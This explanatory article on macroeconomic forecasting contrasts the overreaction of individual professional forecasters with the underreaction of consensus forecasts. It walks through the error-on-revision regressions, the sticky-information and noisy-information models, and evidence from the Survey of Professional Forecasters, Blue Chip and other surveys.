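# Individual overreaction and consensus underreaction in aggregated forecasts

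## What do overreaction and underreaction mean for a forecast?

Economists have collected forecasts from panels of professionals for more than half a century, partly to learn how well people use new information. A forecaster overreacts to news by revising a forecast too much and underreacts by revising it too little. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, examined 22 series of US forecasts, from GDP growth to corporate bond yields. They found that the typical forecaster overreacted, while the average of all forecasts in the same surveys mostly moved too little.

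Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts, because they do not all see the same news. If they did, and each moved too far in its direction, the average would also move too far. Stating the puzzle precisely requires exact definitions of "too far" and "too little", which are measured against different benchmarks.

### Errors, revisions and the consensus

Every forecast has a target, such as US GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2026, and a horizon, the time between the forecast and its target. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low. Croushore and Stark (2019), in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, describe the error as the difference between the projection and the realization. Taken literally, that means the projection minus the realization, which reverses the sign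 of every error.

The outcome used to judge a forecast can change after it is published. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it in each of the next two months, again in July, and more thoroughly about every five years. Bordalo and colleagues measure errors against the first release, which is closest to the data forecasters had. They got similar results with the latest figures.

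A forecast revision is the new forecast minus the previous forecast of the same outcome. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel's median forecast for growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 was 2.3 percent at an annual rate, up from 1.6 percent three months earlier, a revision of +0.7 percentage points. Both forecasts were for the same quarter, but the horizon shrank from two quarters to one. The median forecast for the third quarter of 2027 was 2.2 percent, but it has no revision because the earlier survey did not cover that quarter.

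The median in that example is a consensus forecast, which is the mean or median of many people's forecasts of the same outcome, made at the same time. The forecasters need not agree. Both the mean and the median are commonly used. In *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, Chinn (2026) plots the median of one survey and the mean of another on the same chart.

The choice between mean and median matters more for revisions than for levels. For example, forecasts of 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.3 percent have a mean of 2.2 and a median of 2.0. If the most optimistic forecaster goes from 3.3 to 4.3, the mean rises to 2.4 and the median does not change. Unlike the median, the mean has an error equal to the average of the individual errors, and its revision equals the average of the individual revisions if the same people answer both times. In practice, the respondents change slightly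 between rounds. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 33 respondents and the next one had 32, so a little of any change in a published consensus may come from who replied. Bordalo and colleagues, who use means, found that their results hold when they keep only forecasters present in both rounds.

People average forecasts because it works. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, that combined forecasts perform well, and that combining helps more when the individual forecasts' errors are not highly correlated. A panel whose members know different things therefore has an advantage, but the same diversity also lets their average lag.

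### How far should news move a forecast?

Forecasters receive news as signals, which are noisy evidence about the outcome. A public signal is one that all forecasters see, such as the official unemployment rate. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate are the two most important releases for how professionals update their short-term forecasts. Unemployment news matters particularly for their forecasts of growth and unemployment, while the bill rate tends to matter more for their forecasts of inflation and the bill rate itself.

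A private signal is information that only one forecaster sees. Bordalo and colleagues have in mind things like expertise or contacts in an industry, but they also include individual impressions of public data. Official statistics are free but take effort to digest, so two people may attend to different parts of the same release and form different impressions, each of which is in effect private. The survey data suggest that something like this happens. In 74 percent of quarters, fewer than four in five panelists in one of the surveys revised their real GDP forecasts in the same direction, which would be odd if everyone had interpreted the same evidence with the same model.

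Bayesian updating is the standard account of what a forecaster should do with a signal. In its simplest form it is a weighted step from the old forecast towards the evidence:

new forecast = old forecast + gain × (signal − old forecast)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and the gain is the fraction of the surprise that the forecaster builds into the new forecast. Bordalo and colleagues derive the correct gain for the case where all shocks follow a normal distribution:

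gain = Σ / (Σ + σ²)

Here Σ is the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty before the signal arrives and σ² is the variance of the noise in the signal. Suppose the old forecast is 2 percent and a signal points to 4 percent. If Σ and σ² are equal, the gain is one half and the new forecast should be 3 percent. If σ² is three times Σ, the gain is a quarter and the new forecast should be 2.5 percent. The forecast should move to 4 percent only if the signal has no noise.

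To forecast beyond the present, the forecaster also has to estimate how much of today's situation will last. Persistence (ρ) is the share of a series' current deviation from its average that carries over into the next period. If growth is one point above its average and ρ is 0.8 per quarter, a forecast for two quarters ahead should be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 points above average. A small revision to a long-horizon forecast may therefore be correct.

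A forecaster overreacts by revising a forecast more than the information warrants, and underreacts by revising it less. If the correct gain is one half, a forecaster who goes from 2 to 3.5 percent has overreacted, and one who stops at 2.5 has underreacted. Researchers see the forecasts but not the signals or the noise in them, so they cannot calculate the correct gain. They have to infer overreaction or underreaction from what happens afterwards.

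### Why good forecasts leave no pattern in their errors

Suppose a forecaster finds from her records that when she raises a forecast by one point, the outcome is on average half a point above the new forecast. She could reduce her future errors by adding that half point when she revises. A forecaster who uses her information well has already made every correction of this kind, so nothing she knew when she made the forecast, including the size and direction of her latest revision, can help predict the error.

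Let x be the outcome, and let the forecast at time t be the expected value of x given everything the forecaster knows then, F(t) = E[x | information at t]. The expected error given that same information is E[x | information at t] − F(t), which is zero. The error therefore cannot correlate with anything the forecaster knew at time t.

The same goes for future revisions. If she already expects to raise her forecast next month, she has a reason to raise it today. The expected value of next month's forecast must therefore equal today's forecast, which statisticians call the law of iterated expectations. She may expect her forecast to change, perhaps by a lot, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

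Errors and revisions are two views of one quantity, because today's error is the sum of all the steps still to come:

x − F(t) = [F(t+1) − F(t)] + [F(t+2) − F(t+1)] + … + [x − last forecast]

If errors tend to be positive after upward revisions, then some later revisions, or the final surprise when the statistics appear, must also tend to be positive. This is why a forecast that underreacts often keeps moving in the direction of its first revision.

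This assumes that the forecaster wants to minimise her squared errors and so reports her expected value. If guessing too high hurt her more than guessing too low, she would report a number below that value, and her errors would have a pattern unrelated to how she interprets new information.

The sign convention is easiest to fix with numbers. A forecaster raises her growth forecast from 2 to 3 percent, a revision of +1.

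- The outcome is 3.5 percent. The error is +0.5, the same sign as the revision. She moved in the right direction and stopped short, as an underreacting forecaster would.
- The outcome is 2.5 percent. The error is −0.5, the opposite sign to the revision. She overshot, as an overreacting forecaster would.

The same applies when she cuts a forecast. If she lowers it from 3 to 2 percent and the outcome is 1.5 percent, the revision is −1 and the error is −0.5. The matching signs again suggest underreaction.

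One such case does not prove that a forecaster overreacted or underreacted. Three percent may have been the best possible forecast in August, and a strike in October may have taken half a point off growth. Even a forecaster who handles evidence perfectly will have many misses of both kinds, though they will cancel out on average. Proof requires a pattern across many forecasts, which economists look for by regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions.

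Overreaction and underreaction are distinct from optimism and pessimism. A forecaster who overreacts to both good and bad news will forecast too high after good news and too low after bad news, and the average error will be near zero. Bordalo and colleagues found that the average consensus error was statistically indistinguishable from zero for most of their variables. The main exceptions were interest rates, which fell over the decades they studied while forecasters only partly adjusted to the trend.

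### Too little compared with what?

The argument about predictable errors applies to a single forecaster and the information she had. It sets the weaker of two benchmarks, which is that she uses her own information rationally. She meets it if her revisions do not predict her errors, even if she knew very little.

Full-information rational expectations is the more demanding benchmark, in which all forecasters have the same complete information and use it optimally. They therefore all submit the same forecast, which is also the consensus, and revisions do not predict either individual or consensus errors.

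The two benchmarks differ when people hold different information. No panelist knows the others' forecasts when she makes her own, so she doesn't know the average revision in that round. That revision may therefore predict the average error even if every panelist made full use of what she knew. Bordalo and colleagues conclude that an underreacting consensus contradicts full-information rational expectations but not rational expectations as such. An individual whose own revisions predict her own errors does contradict rational expectations, because she knew her revision when she made it.

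The consensus underreacts if it moves less than a fully informed forecaster's prediction would, and individuals overreact if they revise their forecasts by more than their own information justifies. These claims are compatible because they use different benchmarks. The combination is still surprising, because individual overreaction should push the average towards overreaction too, yet in most series the average lags.

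Economists have long disagreed about whether survey forecasts pass tests of rationality, and Croushore and Stark recount some of the exchanges. In 1985, Victor Zarnowitz reported some evidence of bias in professional inflation forecasts. Michael Keane and David Runkle replied in 1990 that the bias disappeared when they used the data as they stood at the time, and that individual forecasts looked rational. Carl Bonham and Richard Cohen revisited that work in 2001 and concluded the opposite.

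### The two surveys behind most of the evidence

Most of these arguments concern the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Its panelists forecast for a living, mainly at forecasting firms, banks and other financial institutions. Some are economists at trade groups or manufacturers, and a few are academics. Croushore and Stark report that nearly all the panelists who answered a special survey in 2009 supplemented their models with their own judgement.

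The survey is quarterly. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff send out the questionnaire on the day the BEA publishes its first GDP estimate, set a deadline about ten days later and publish the results about three days after that. The bank's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) adds that the form lists recent official data and that the monthly employment report almost always comes out before the deadline, so panelists share a good deal of public information. They forecast the current quarter and the next four, along with annual averages. Bordalo and colleagues put participation at around 40 people per round from 1968 to 2016, the years they studied. Participation has lately been a little lower. The *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 37 respondents, and the number fell to the low thirties in the next two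 rounds.

The bank keeps answers anonymous by publishing each individual forecast under an ID number. It separately thanks participants by name, but never links the names to the numbers. Croushore and Stark say the bank is firm about this policy because of work by Owen Lamont, who found signs in a *Business Week* survey that some forecasters gave extreme numbers instead of accurate ones, perhaps for the publicity. Stark ran Lamont's tests on the bank's anonymous survey and found no sign of this.

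Blue Chip is a commercial survey of around 40 major financial institutions that discloses who made each forecast. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, now puts the number at 40 to 50 economists and institutions in *The trusted benchmark for economic and financial decision-making*. The survey comes out around the start of each month in two editions, one on economic indicators and the other on interest rates and financial markets. Bordalo and colleagues used the financial edition because only it had historical forecasts for each panelist. They typed in the older individual forecasts from PDF files and kept only the March, June, September and December issues to match the quarterly survey. In both surveys the median panelist stays for about 16 quarters, which gives few observations for judging any one person.

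Crowd forecasting platforms differ from both these surveys and betting markets. Metaculus, for example, publishes median forecasts on AI and many other topics. Unlike the surveys, it lets anyone answer at any time while a question is open, so its aggregate can mix forecasts made at very different times. Unlike traders in a betting market, its participants only submit forecasts, so nobody can profit by betting against an outdated number.

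## How do forecast errors reveal a sluggish consensus?

Economists test whether a consensus moves too little by regressing its errors on its revisions. William Nordhaus suggested a test of this kind in 1987. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, gave it its present form by deriving the slope it should have if forecasters are rational but lack full information. For each survey round they take the average forecast, its change since the previous round and its eventual error, and estimate

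consensus error = c + β × consensus revision + residual

The constant c captures any steady optimism or pessimism. The slope β is the consensus coefficient. Under full-information rational expectations, β is zero because revisions cannot predict errors. If β is 0.5, the consensus tends to be half a point too low after a one-point upward revision, which is underreaction. A negative β would mean overreaction.

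Older tests regressed errors on information forecasters had access to at the time, such as past inflation or interest rates. Coibion and Gorodnichenko object that anyone who tries enough variables will find one that predicts the errors. Finding one also does little to explain why the forecasts went wrong or to show whether the mistake is large enough to matter. Their regression has a single predictor, chosen on theoretical grounds, and its slope measures how slowly information gets into the forecasts.

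### Two models of slow information

In the sticky-information model, which N. Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed in 2002, gathering and digesting news is costly, so people do it only occasionally. Each period a share λ of forecasters does not update and keeps the old forecast. The rest learn everything there is to know and switch to the fully informed forecast. Chance determines who updates, so the people who stand still have, on average, the same forecast as the whole panel had last time. The new consensus is therefore a weighted average:

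new consensus = λ × old consensus + (1 − λ) × fully informed forecast

Rearranging gives the distance the consensus still has to go:

fully informed forecast − new consensus = λ/(1 − λ) × (new consensus − old consensus)

The outcome differs from the fully informed forecast only by later surprises, which nobody could have predicted. Replacing one with the other adds an unpredictable term and leaves the slope alone:

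consensus error = λ/(1 − λ) × consensus revision + later surprises

In the noisy-information model, which goes back to work by Michael Woodford and Christopher Sims, forecasters update every period but can't see the true state of the economy. Each gets a noisy private signal and moves towards it by the gain G, as in the Bayesian formula. In a large panel the noise cancels out, so the consensus moves a fraction G of the way to the fully informed forecast. The equation above then holds with 1 − G in place of λ, and the slope is (1 − G)/G.

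Each forecaster is right to discount her signal, because it may be wrong. The average of all the signals is much more reliable, but nobody sees it, so the average forecast moves only as much as the individually discounted signals imply.

Averaging cancels only private noise. If everyone reads the same misleading statistic, the mistake stays in the average and an ordinary regression no longer recovers G. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's conclusions barely changed when they allowed for this by re-estimating with instrumental variables, which isolate the part of each revision that shared noise in the latest data could not have caused.

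### What the inflation estimate implies

Their main estimate uses average inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1969 and 2010. The forecasts cover the current quarter and the next three, and the outcomes are the official figures as they stood a year later. The slope was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, which means that when the panel raised its average forecast by one point, inflation tended to be 1.23 points above the new forecast. The consensus had therefore risen by less than half the amount needed to match the outcome.

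In the noisy-information model, (1 − G)/G = 1.23 gives G = 1/2.23, or about 0.45, so forecasters put a weight of about 45 percent on new information and 55 percent on their previous forecast. In the sticky-information model, λ = 1.23/2.23, or about 0.55, so about 55 percent of the panel does not update in a given quarter. The average time between updates is 1/(1 − λ), or about 2.2 quarters (six to seven months).

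Suppose news raises the fully informed forecast from 2 to 4 percent. With a gain of 0.45, the consensus rises to 2.9 percent. The revision is 0.9 points and the shortfall is 1.1 points, about 1.2 times the revision. If no further news arrives, the consensus rises by another 0.5 points in the next quarter and by just under 0.3 in the one after.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.50 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.25 to 2.2. That range implies an average wait of between four and ten months. The case for slow information therefore rests partly on two further checks. Both models imply that the new and old forecasts should enter the regression with equal and opposite coefficients, since only the difference between them matters. When Coibion and Gorodnichenko entered them separately, the coefficients were 1.24 and −1.27.

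They also tried four variables that earlier economists had found to predict errors in inflation forecasts: past inflation, the Treasury bill rate, oil prices and unemployment. All four predicted the errors in their data too. Once they added the forecast revision, the first three no longer helped, as the models imply, but unemployment still did, which neither model can explain. They suggest this may be a statistical accident or reflect the ordinary relationship between unemployment and inflation, but concede that it could also be evidence against the models.

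### Other variables and countries

Coibion and Gorodnichenko then pooled forecasts of many variables at several horizons. The international data come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys forecasters in many countries, and cover inflation, GDP, consumption, industrial production and interest rates. The last two columns of the table below show the gain and waiting time implied by each slope.

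| Forecasts | Years | Slope (standard error) | Gain | Average wait between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation | 1969–2010 | 1.23 (0.50) | 0.45 | 6.7 months |
| Five US variables | 1968–2010 | 0.39 (0.18) | 0.72 | 4.2 months |
| Thirteen US variables | 1982–2010 | 0.65 (0.19) | 0.60 | 5.0 months |
| Five variables in twelve countries | 1989–2010 | 0.69 (0.14) | 0.59 | 5.1 months |

Inflation is therefore an extreme case, and a slope of 0.4 to 0.7 is more typical. The slope was positive and statistically significant in all twelve countries, ranging from about 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also found that the slope fell during recessions.

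Errors can still be hard to predict when the slope is statistically significant. Revisions explained about a fifth of the variation in US inflation errors, but only 2 to 3 percent in the two pooled US samples and about 5 percent internationally. Most of the error in a consensus forecast comes from news that arrives after the forecast is made.

Differences between variables help distinguish the sticky-information model from the noisy-information model. In the sticky-information model, a forecaster who updates learns everything at once, so λ should be the same for inflation, housing starts and interest rates. The data for the thirteen US variables clearly reject this prediction. The noisy-information model allows a different gain for each variable. The gain should be higher when a series is persistent, because today's signal is more informative about the future, and lower when the signal is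 noisy. As predicted, slopes across countries and variables were lower for persistent series and mostly higher for noisy ones. Persistence and noise explained 20 to 30 percent of the differences in slopes.

### How long errors last after a shock

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008) had measured the delay another way in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* They identified unexpected changes in monetary policy, technology and oil prices, and tracked the average error in year-ahead inflation forecasts after each. The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Blue Chip survey and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers.

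After an oil shock that raised inflation, forecasts rose too, but by less than inflation did, and the errors stayed positive for some time. Technology shocks lowered inflation and were followed by a run of negative errors. The errors shrank with a half-life of six months to a year. The evidence was weak for monetary policy shocks, perhaps because they explained no more than 5 percent of the variation in inflation and so gave forecasters little to react to.

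That half-life suggests that the consensus adjusts more slowly than the later regression implies. With a gain of 0.45 per quarter, half of the gap closes in about three and a half months. The comparison is loose, because the size of an error also depends on how inflation develops after the shock.

The 2008 results did not settle which model is better. In the sticky-information model, some forecasters have heard about a shock and others have not, so disagreement between them should widen after it. Disagreement did not widen noticeably, except among consumers after oil shocks. However, errors faded at similar rates after different kinds of shock, which fits sticky information better. If forecasters chose what to watch, they should follow the most important shocks more closely, and their errors should fade faster after those shocks.

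### A test that needs no outcomes

Both models also predict that one consensus revision will resemble the last. Taking the equation for the new consensus and subtracting the same equation for the previous period gives

new revision = λ × previous revision + (1 − λ) × change in the fully informed forecast

A change in the fully informed forecast is by definition news, so nobody can predict it. Regressing each revision on the previous one therefore gives a slope of λ, or 1 − G in the noisy-information model. A slope of 0.5 in this test corresponds to a slope of 1 when regressing errors on revisions.

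Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, used this version, which Nordhaus had also proposed. With it, researchers don't have to decide which release of the official data counts as the outcome, and they can study countries where nobody has kept the early releases. The study used almost 189,000 individual forecasts of annual GDP growth in 36 countries, which Consensus Economics collected between 1989 and 2010. Dovern and colleagues compared the change in the average forecast over three months with its change over the previous three months. The two periods must not overlap, because a monthly change that appeared on both sides of the regression would create a correlation by itself.

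The slope was about 0.5 for both advanced and emerging economies. Taken literally, this means that forecasters either update about every six months or give their old forecast half the weight. This is close to the estimate for US inflation, although it concerns another variable and mostly other countries. But the slope depended heavily on the forecast horizon. For advanced economies it ranged from about 0.25 to 0.94 and was highest for forecasts made around the turn of the year. Dovern and colleagues suggest that forecasters may then shift their attention from the current year to the next. Revisions were also much less persistent for individual forecasters, so part of the persistence arises only when forecasts are averaged.

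### How often do professionals actually revise?

In the sticky-information model, forecasters who do not update should submit the same number as before, so individual forecasts can be used to test the model. Dovern and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of forecasters changed their growth forecast at least once in three months, whereas a consensus slope of 0.5 implies that only half should have. Philippe Andrade and Hervé Le Bihan counted revisions in the European Central Bank's quarterly survey and found that about three quarters of forecasters revised each time, which means that a forecaster revised once every four months on average.

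Monthly data show even more frequent revisions. *Direct Evidence on Sticky Information from the Revision Behavior of Professional Forecasters* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2015) tracks the economists in the *Wall Street Journal* survey from 2003 to 2013. From one month to the next, about a third left their forecast of the ten-year Treasury bond rate unchanged. The share was 30 to 45 percent for unemployment and 55 to 65 percent for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve targets. If each month's decision were independent, more than 90 percent would revise their unemployment forecast at least once a quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because some economists revise far less often than others.

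An unchanged forecast does not prove that the forecaster ignored the news. Before late 2008 the Federal Reserve moved its interest rate target in steps of a quarter point, and most economists in the survey forecast in the same steps. An economist could study every data release for two months and still have no reason to change the forecast by a quarter point. Rounding has a similar effect on growth forecasts. In simulations by Andrade and Le Bihan, cited by Dovern and colleagues, forecasters who update continuously but round to one decimal place appear to revise only 80 to 90 percent of the time.

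Some revisions reflect very little thought. Mitchell and Pearce give the example of someone forecasting average inflation for a calendar year. When the April figure comes out, she replaces her guess with it, and her annual forecast changes even if she has not reconsidered the remaining months. Mitchell and Pearce avoided this problem by choosing questions about a single day or month.

Researchers have interpreted these counts differently. Mitchell and Pearce think the many unchanged forecasts support the idea that revising is costly, though they doubt that people who revise this often can cause economic effects that last several quarters. Dovern and colleagues see evidence against sticky information, and for professional forecasters their interpretation is better supported. Infrequent updating can produce a slope of 0.5 only if half the panel leaves its forecasts unchanged each quarter, and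 far fewer do. Noisy information can produce that slope even if everyone revises every quarter. The economists in the *Wall Street Journal* survey were also more likely to revise after the variable had moved a lot, whereas in the basic sticky-information model the timing of revisions does not depend on events.

### What a positive slope says about rationality

A positive consensus coefficient lets us reject full information but not rationality, because panelists cannot correct the average error without knowing how far the others have revised their forecasts. People who read the survey afterwards have that information and can make the correction. If the consensus inflation forecast has just risen from 2 to 2.3 percent, a reader who trusts the slope of 1.23 would multiply it by the 0.3-point revision, add the resulting 0.37 points, and expect inflation of about 2.7 percent. Coibion and Gorodnichenko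 cite Christopher Crowe's calculation that such corrections would have cut the mean squared error of consensus forecasts by about 5 percent between 2007 and 2009.

This defence of the forecasters is weaker when it comes to the previous round's average revision, which they could look up. The Philadelphia Fed publishes each survey long before the next one, and Dovern and colleagues think the Consensus Economics panelists probably know what their competitors forecast a month earlier. A panelist could use the last average revision to improve her next forecast. The simple noisy-information model leaves this out because its forecasters learn only from their own signals.

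Forecasters might also move slowly on purpose, because clients may lose confidence in someone whose story changes every quarter. Suppose a forecaster has full information but minimises her squared error plus a penalty of α times her squared revision. She will then stop short of her true belief by α times her revision, and the consensus will have a slope of α, which is indistinguishable from the effect of slow information in a regression on averages.

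Coibion and Gorodnichenko looked for groups with less reason to protect a reputation. They estimated a slope of 0.74 for consumers, who answer the Michigan survey anonymously. For inflation expectations derived from financial markets, where traders have money at stake, the slope was about 2, though with a standard error above 1. The same method gave 1.26 for professionals, so slow adjustment does not seem limited to people with clients. They also compared professions using the Livingston Survey, an older twice-yearly panel. Academics publish their forecasts for outsiders and should care most about looking consistent, but their slope was 0.45, against 0.82 for commercial banks. Both standard errors exceed 0.2, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

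They also considered whether forecasters share the same information but use different models of the economy. If so, those with better models should consistently beat the average, but hardly anyone does.

Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, rejects the charitable reading, having found that individual US and European professionals and US consumers cling inefficiently to their own earlier forecasts, which neither model allows. Bordalo and colleagues regressed individuals' forecast errors on their forecast revisions and mostly found the opposite sign to the consensus result. Consensus data cannot settle this dispute, because noisy private information and deliberate smoothing can produce the same slope in average forecasts.

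## What do the individual forecasts in the same surveys show?

Bordalo and colleagues tested whether individual forecasters are rational by running the error-on-revision regression on each person's forecasts as well as on the average forecast. They used 22 series covering 18 variables, because real GDP and three of the interest rates appear in both the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip. The longest series run from late 1968 to 2016, and the shortest, for yields on lower-rated corporate bonds, starts in 2000.

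All the forecasts are for about a year ahead. For variables that grow, such as GDP, the target is growth from the last quarter with official figures to three quarters after the survey. In May 2015, the target was growth from the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2016. The revision was the panelist's May forecast minus their February forecast of the same growth. For unemployment and interest rates, the target is the level three quarters ahead. Three quarters is the longest horizon at which a forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters can be compared with an earlier forecast of the same target.

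In the pooled version of the individual regression, Bordalo and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts of a variable and estimated one constant and one slope, the individual coefficient. If that coefficient is −0.2, a forecaster who raises her forecast by one point tends to overshoot by 0.2 points, so she would have done better to raise it by 0.8.

Forty panelists do not provide forty independent tests, because their forecast errors are correlated. If a recession arrives, for example, nearly all of them will have forecast too much growth. The standard errors in the pooled regressions account for this correlation, and for correlation between one panelist's errors in different quarters.

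### Opposite signs

The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series, nine of them significant at the 5 percent level and three more at the 10 percent level. The pooled individual coefficient was negative in 14 series, eight of them significant at the 5 percent level and four more at the 10 percent level. The table gives six examples from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with standard errors in brackets. The last column shows the median slope from separate regressions for each forecaster.

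| Variable | Consensus | Individual, pooled | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 (0.21) | −0.22 (0.07) | −0.20 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 (0.30) | −0.16 (0.09) | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 (0.23) | −0.59 (0.07) | −0.52 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.12) | 0.23 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.28 |
| GDP-price inflation | 1.41 (0.21) | 0.18 (0.13) | −0.11 |

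The difference between average and individual forecasts is clearest for nominal GDP growth. When the average forecast rose by one point, actual growth tended to be 0.56 points above the new average, but when an individual raised her forecast by one point, growth tended to be 0.22 points below her new forecast. Both results come from forecasts made by the same people in the same weeks.

Only nine of the 22 series combined a positive consensus coefficient with a negative pooled individual one, and both were significant at the 5 percent level only for nominal GDP. At the 10 percent level, both were also significant for real GDP (in the Survey of Professional Forecasters), industrial production, and state and local government consumption. For yields on bonds of five years or more, individuals overreacted but the consensus coefficient was close to zero, between −0.18 and 0.21. For short-term interest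 rates and unemployment, both coefficients were positive.

The consensus coefficient is higher than the individual one in all 22 series. Averaging moved the slope towards underreaction even for federal government consumption, where both coefficients were negative. The description "individuals overreact and the consensus underreacts" fits much of the macroeconomic data, but the gap between the two coefficients is the more general finding.

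### What a pooled slope hides

A pooled regression mixes differences between forecasters with the way each one responds to news. Some forecasters are always more optimistic than others. An optimist starts too high and revises down as data arrive, so her revisions and errors are both negative on average, while a pessimist's are both positive. Pooling them creates a positive relationship between revisions and errors, even if neither forecaster underreacts to news.

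Suppose an optimist's first forecast of each outcome is 0.8 points too high and she takes off 0.2 points per quarter. Three quarters before the outcome, her average revision is −0.2 and her average error is −0.6. A pessimist does the reverse. Both also overreact to news, with an individual slope of −0.2, and their revisions vary around their averages with a variance of 1. The pooled slope is then

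(−0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ −0.08

More than half of the overreaction has disappeared from the estimate. The usual remedy is to give each forecaster her own constant, called a fixed effect, so that the slope depends only on how each person's errors and revisions vary around her own averages. In this example, that restores the slope of −0.2.

When Bordalo and colleagues added fixed effects, the number of negative individual coefficients rose from 14 to 16, and the number significant at the 5 percent level rose from 8 to 12. The bias therefore existed in the real data, but it did not produce the main result and, if anything, hid some of the overreaction.

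A regression with fixed effects still estimates one slope for all forecasters, and those who make many large revisions have more influence on it. Running a separate regression for each forecaster avoids this. The median slope was negative in 17 of the 22 series. To judge its precision, Bordalo and colleagues repeatedly drew blocks of 20 quarters at random from the data and recalculated the median each time. The median was significantly negative at the 5 percent level in 13 series.

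Each forecaster's regression is weak evidence about that forecaster because the records are short, even though Bordalo and colleagues excluded people with fewer than ten observations. For most variables, 20 to 30 percent of forecasters had a significantly negative slope, and about 5 percent had a significantly positive one. This imbalance is informative because chance alone would produce about as many significant positive slopes as negative ones.

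### Unemployment and short-term interest rates

Individuals underreacted in four series: unemployment, the federal funds rate, and the three-month Treasury rate, which is counted once for each of the two surveys. The four pooled coefficients are statistically significant and between 0.20 and 0.34, and the medians are also positive. The median for unemployment is +0.23 in Bordalo and colleagues' table, although they remark in the text that the median forecaster appears to overreact on unemployment.

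These variables change slowly. Bordalo and colleagues estimated the persistence of every series and found that more persistent series tend to have higher individual coefficients, meaning less overreaction. The correlation was 0.49 for the pooled coefficients and 0.37 for the medians, though the second was significant only at the 10 percent level. Several of the 22 series are versions of the same interest rate, so these correlations are based on fewer than 22 independent points. Their model of diagnostic expectations, in which people overweight outcomes that recent news has made more likely, predicts less overreaction for persistent series but does not predict underreaction, which they acknowledge they cannot yet explain.

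Inertia may play some part, since the four series also have the highest shares of unchanged forecasts. In an average quarter, 15 to 23 percent of panelists kept the same forecast, compared with 2 percent for GDP in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Rounding accounts for some of this.

A single revision may also be too crude a measure of news. Many economic series build up for a while after a shock and then partly reverse. A forecaster who raises her forecasts for the next few quarters may expect either a long boom or an early peak. For series with this pattern, Bordalo and colleagues therefore regressed the three-quarter-ahead forecast error on the revisions to both the one-quarter-ahead and two-quarter-ahead forecasts.

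In most of these series, forecasters who had raised their two-quarter forecast made three-quarter forecasts that were too high, while those who had raised their one-quarter forecast made three-quarter forecasts that were too low. This pattern would be expected if forecasters exaggerate both the build-up and the reversal. On this test, they overreacted even for unemployment and short-term rates. The result depends on describing each series correctly, so it makes underreaction in these series less certain but doesn't rule it out.

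Individual forecasters also underreact outside macroeconomics. Bordalo and colleagues cite Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and co-authors, who found that stock analysts mostly underreact when they forecast company earnings a year ahead.

### The inflation forecasts

Coibion and Gorodnichenko based their main estimate on the GDP price index, the best-known example of consensus underreaction. For this series, Bordalo and colleagues found a large consensus coefficient, 1.41, but a pooled individual coefficient of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.13. The individual result is compatible with rational forecasting from noisy private information and provides no clear evidence of overreaction.

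Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found a different result for the same variable in the same survey. They used year-ahead forecasts from 1970 to early 2020 and gave each forecaster a separate constant (a fixed effect). Their individual coefficient was −0.20 (standard error 0.07), while their consensus coefficient was 1.12. Part of the difference probably comes from the fixed effects, which remove the upward bias from lasting optimism and pessimism. The years and exact horizon also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

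The estimate for individual forecasts implies modest overreaction. Revisions explained only about 2 percent of the variation in individual inflation errors, compared with about 19 percent in the consensus regression. A forecaster who made every revision a fifth smaller would make somewhat smaller errors on average but would hardly notice the difference in any one year.

In an early version of *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, Kučinskas and Peters inferred biases from how forecast errors evolve after a shock. They found underreaction in both individual and consensus inflation forecasts. For inflation, then, consensus underreaction is well established, while individual overreaction depends more on how economists measure it.

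### Other surveys and later data

Broer and Kohlhas repeated their regressions for other variables, and with data from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and the Livingston Survey, whose panel includes economists from a wider range of businesses. Standard errors are again in brackets.

| Forecasts | Consensus | Individual, with fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer prices | 0.28 (0.23) | −0.29 (0.10) |
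| US real GDP | 0.78 (0.26) | −0.19 (0.06) |
| US GDP prices, since 1992 | 0.57 (0.25) | −0.38 (0.05) |
| US real GDP, since 1992 | 0.60 (0.38) | −0.09 (0.14) |
| US consumer prices, Livingston | 1.18 (0.74) | −0.27 (0.08) |
| US real GDP, Livingston | 0.27 (0.20) | −0.33 (0.13) |
| Euro-area consumer prices | 0.50 (0.44) | −0.17 (0.18) |
| Euro-area real GDP | 0.62 (0.23) | 0.41 (0.17) |

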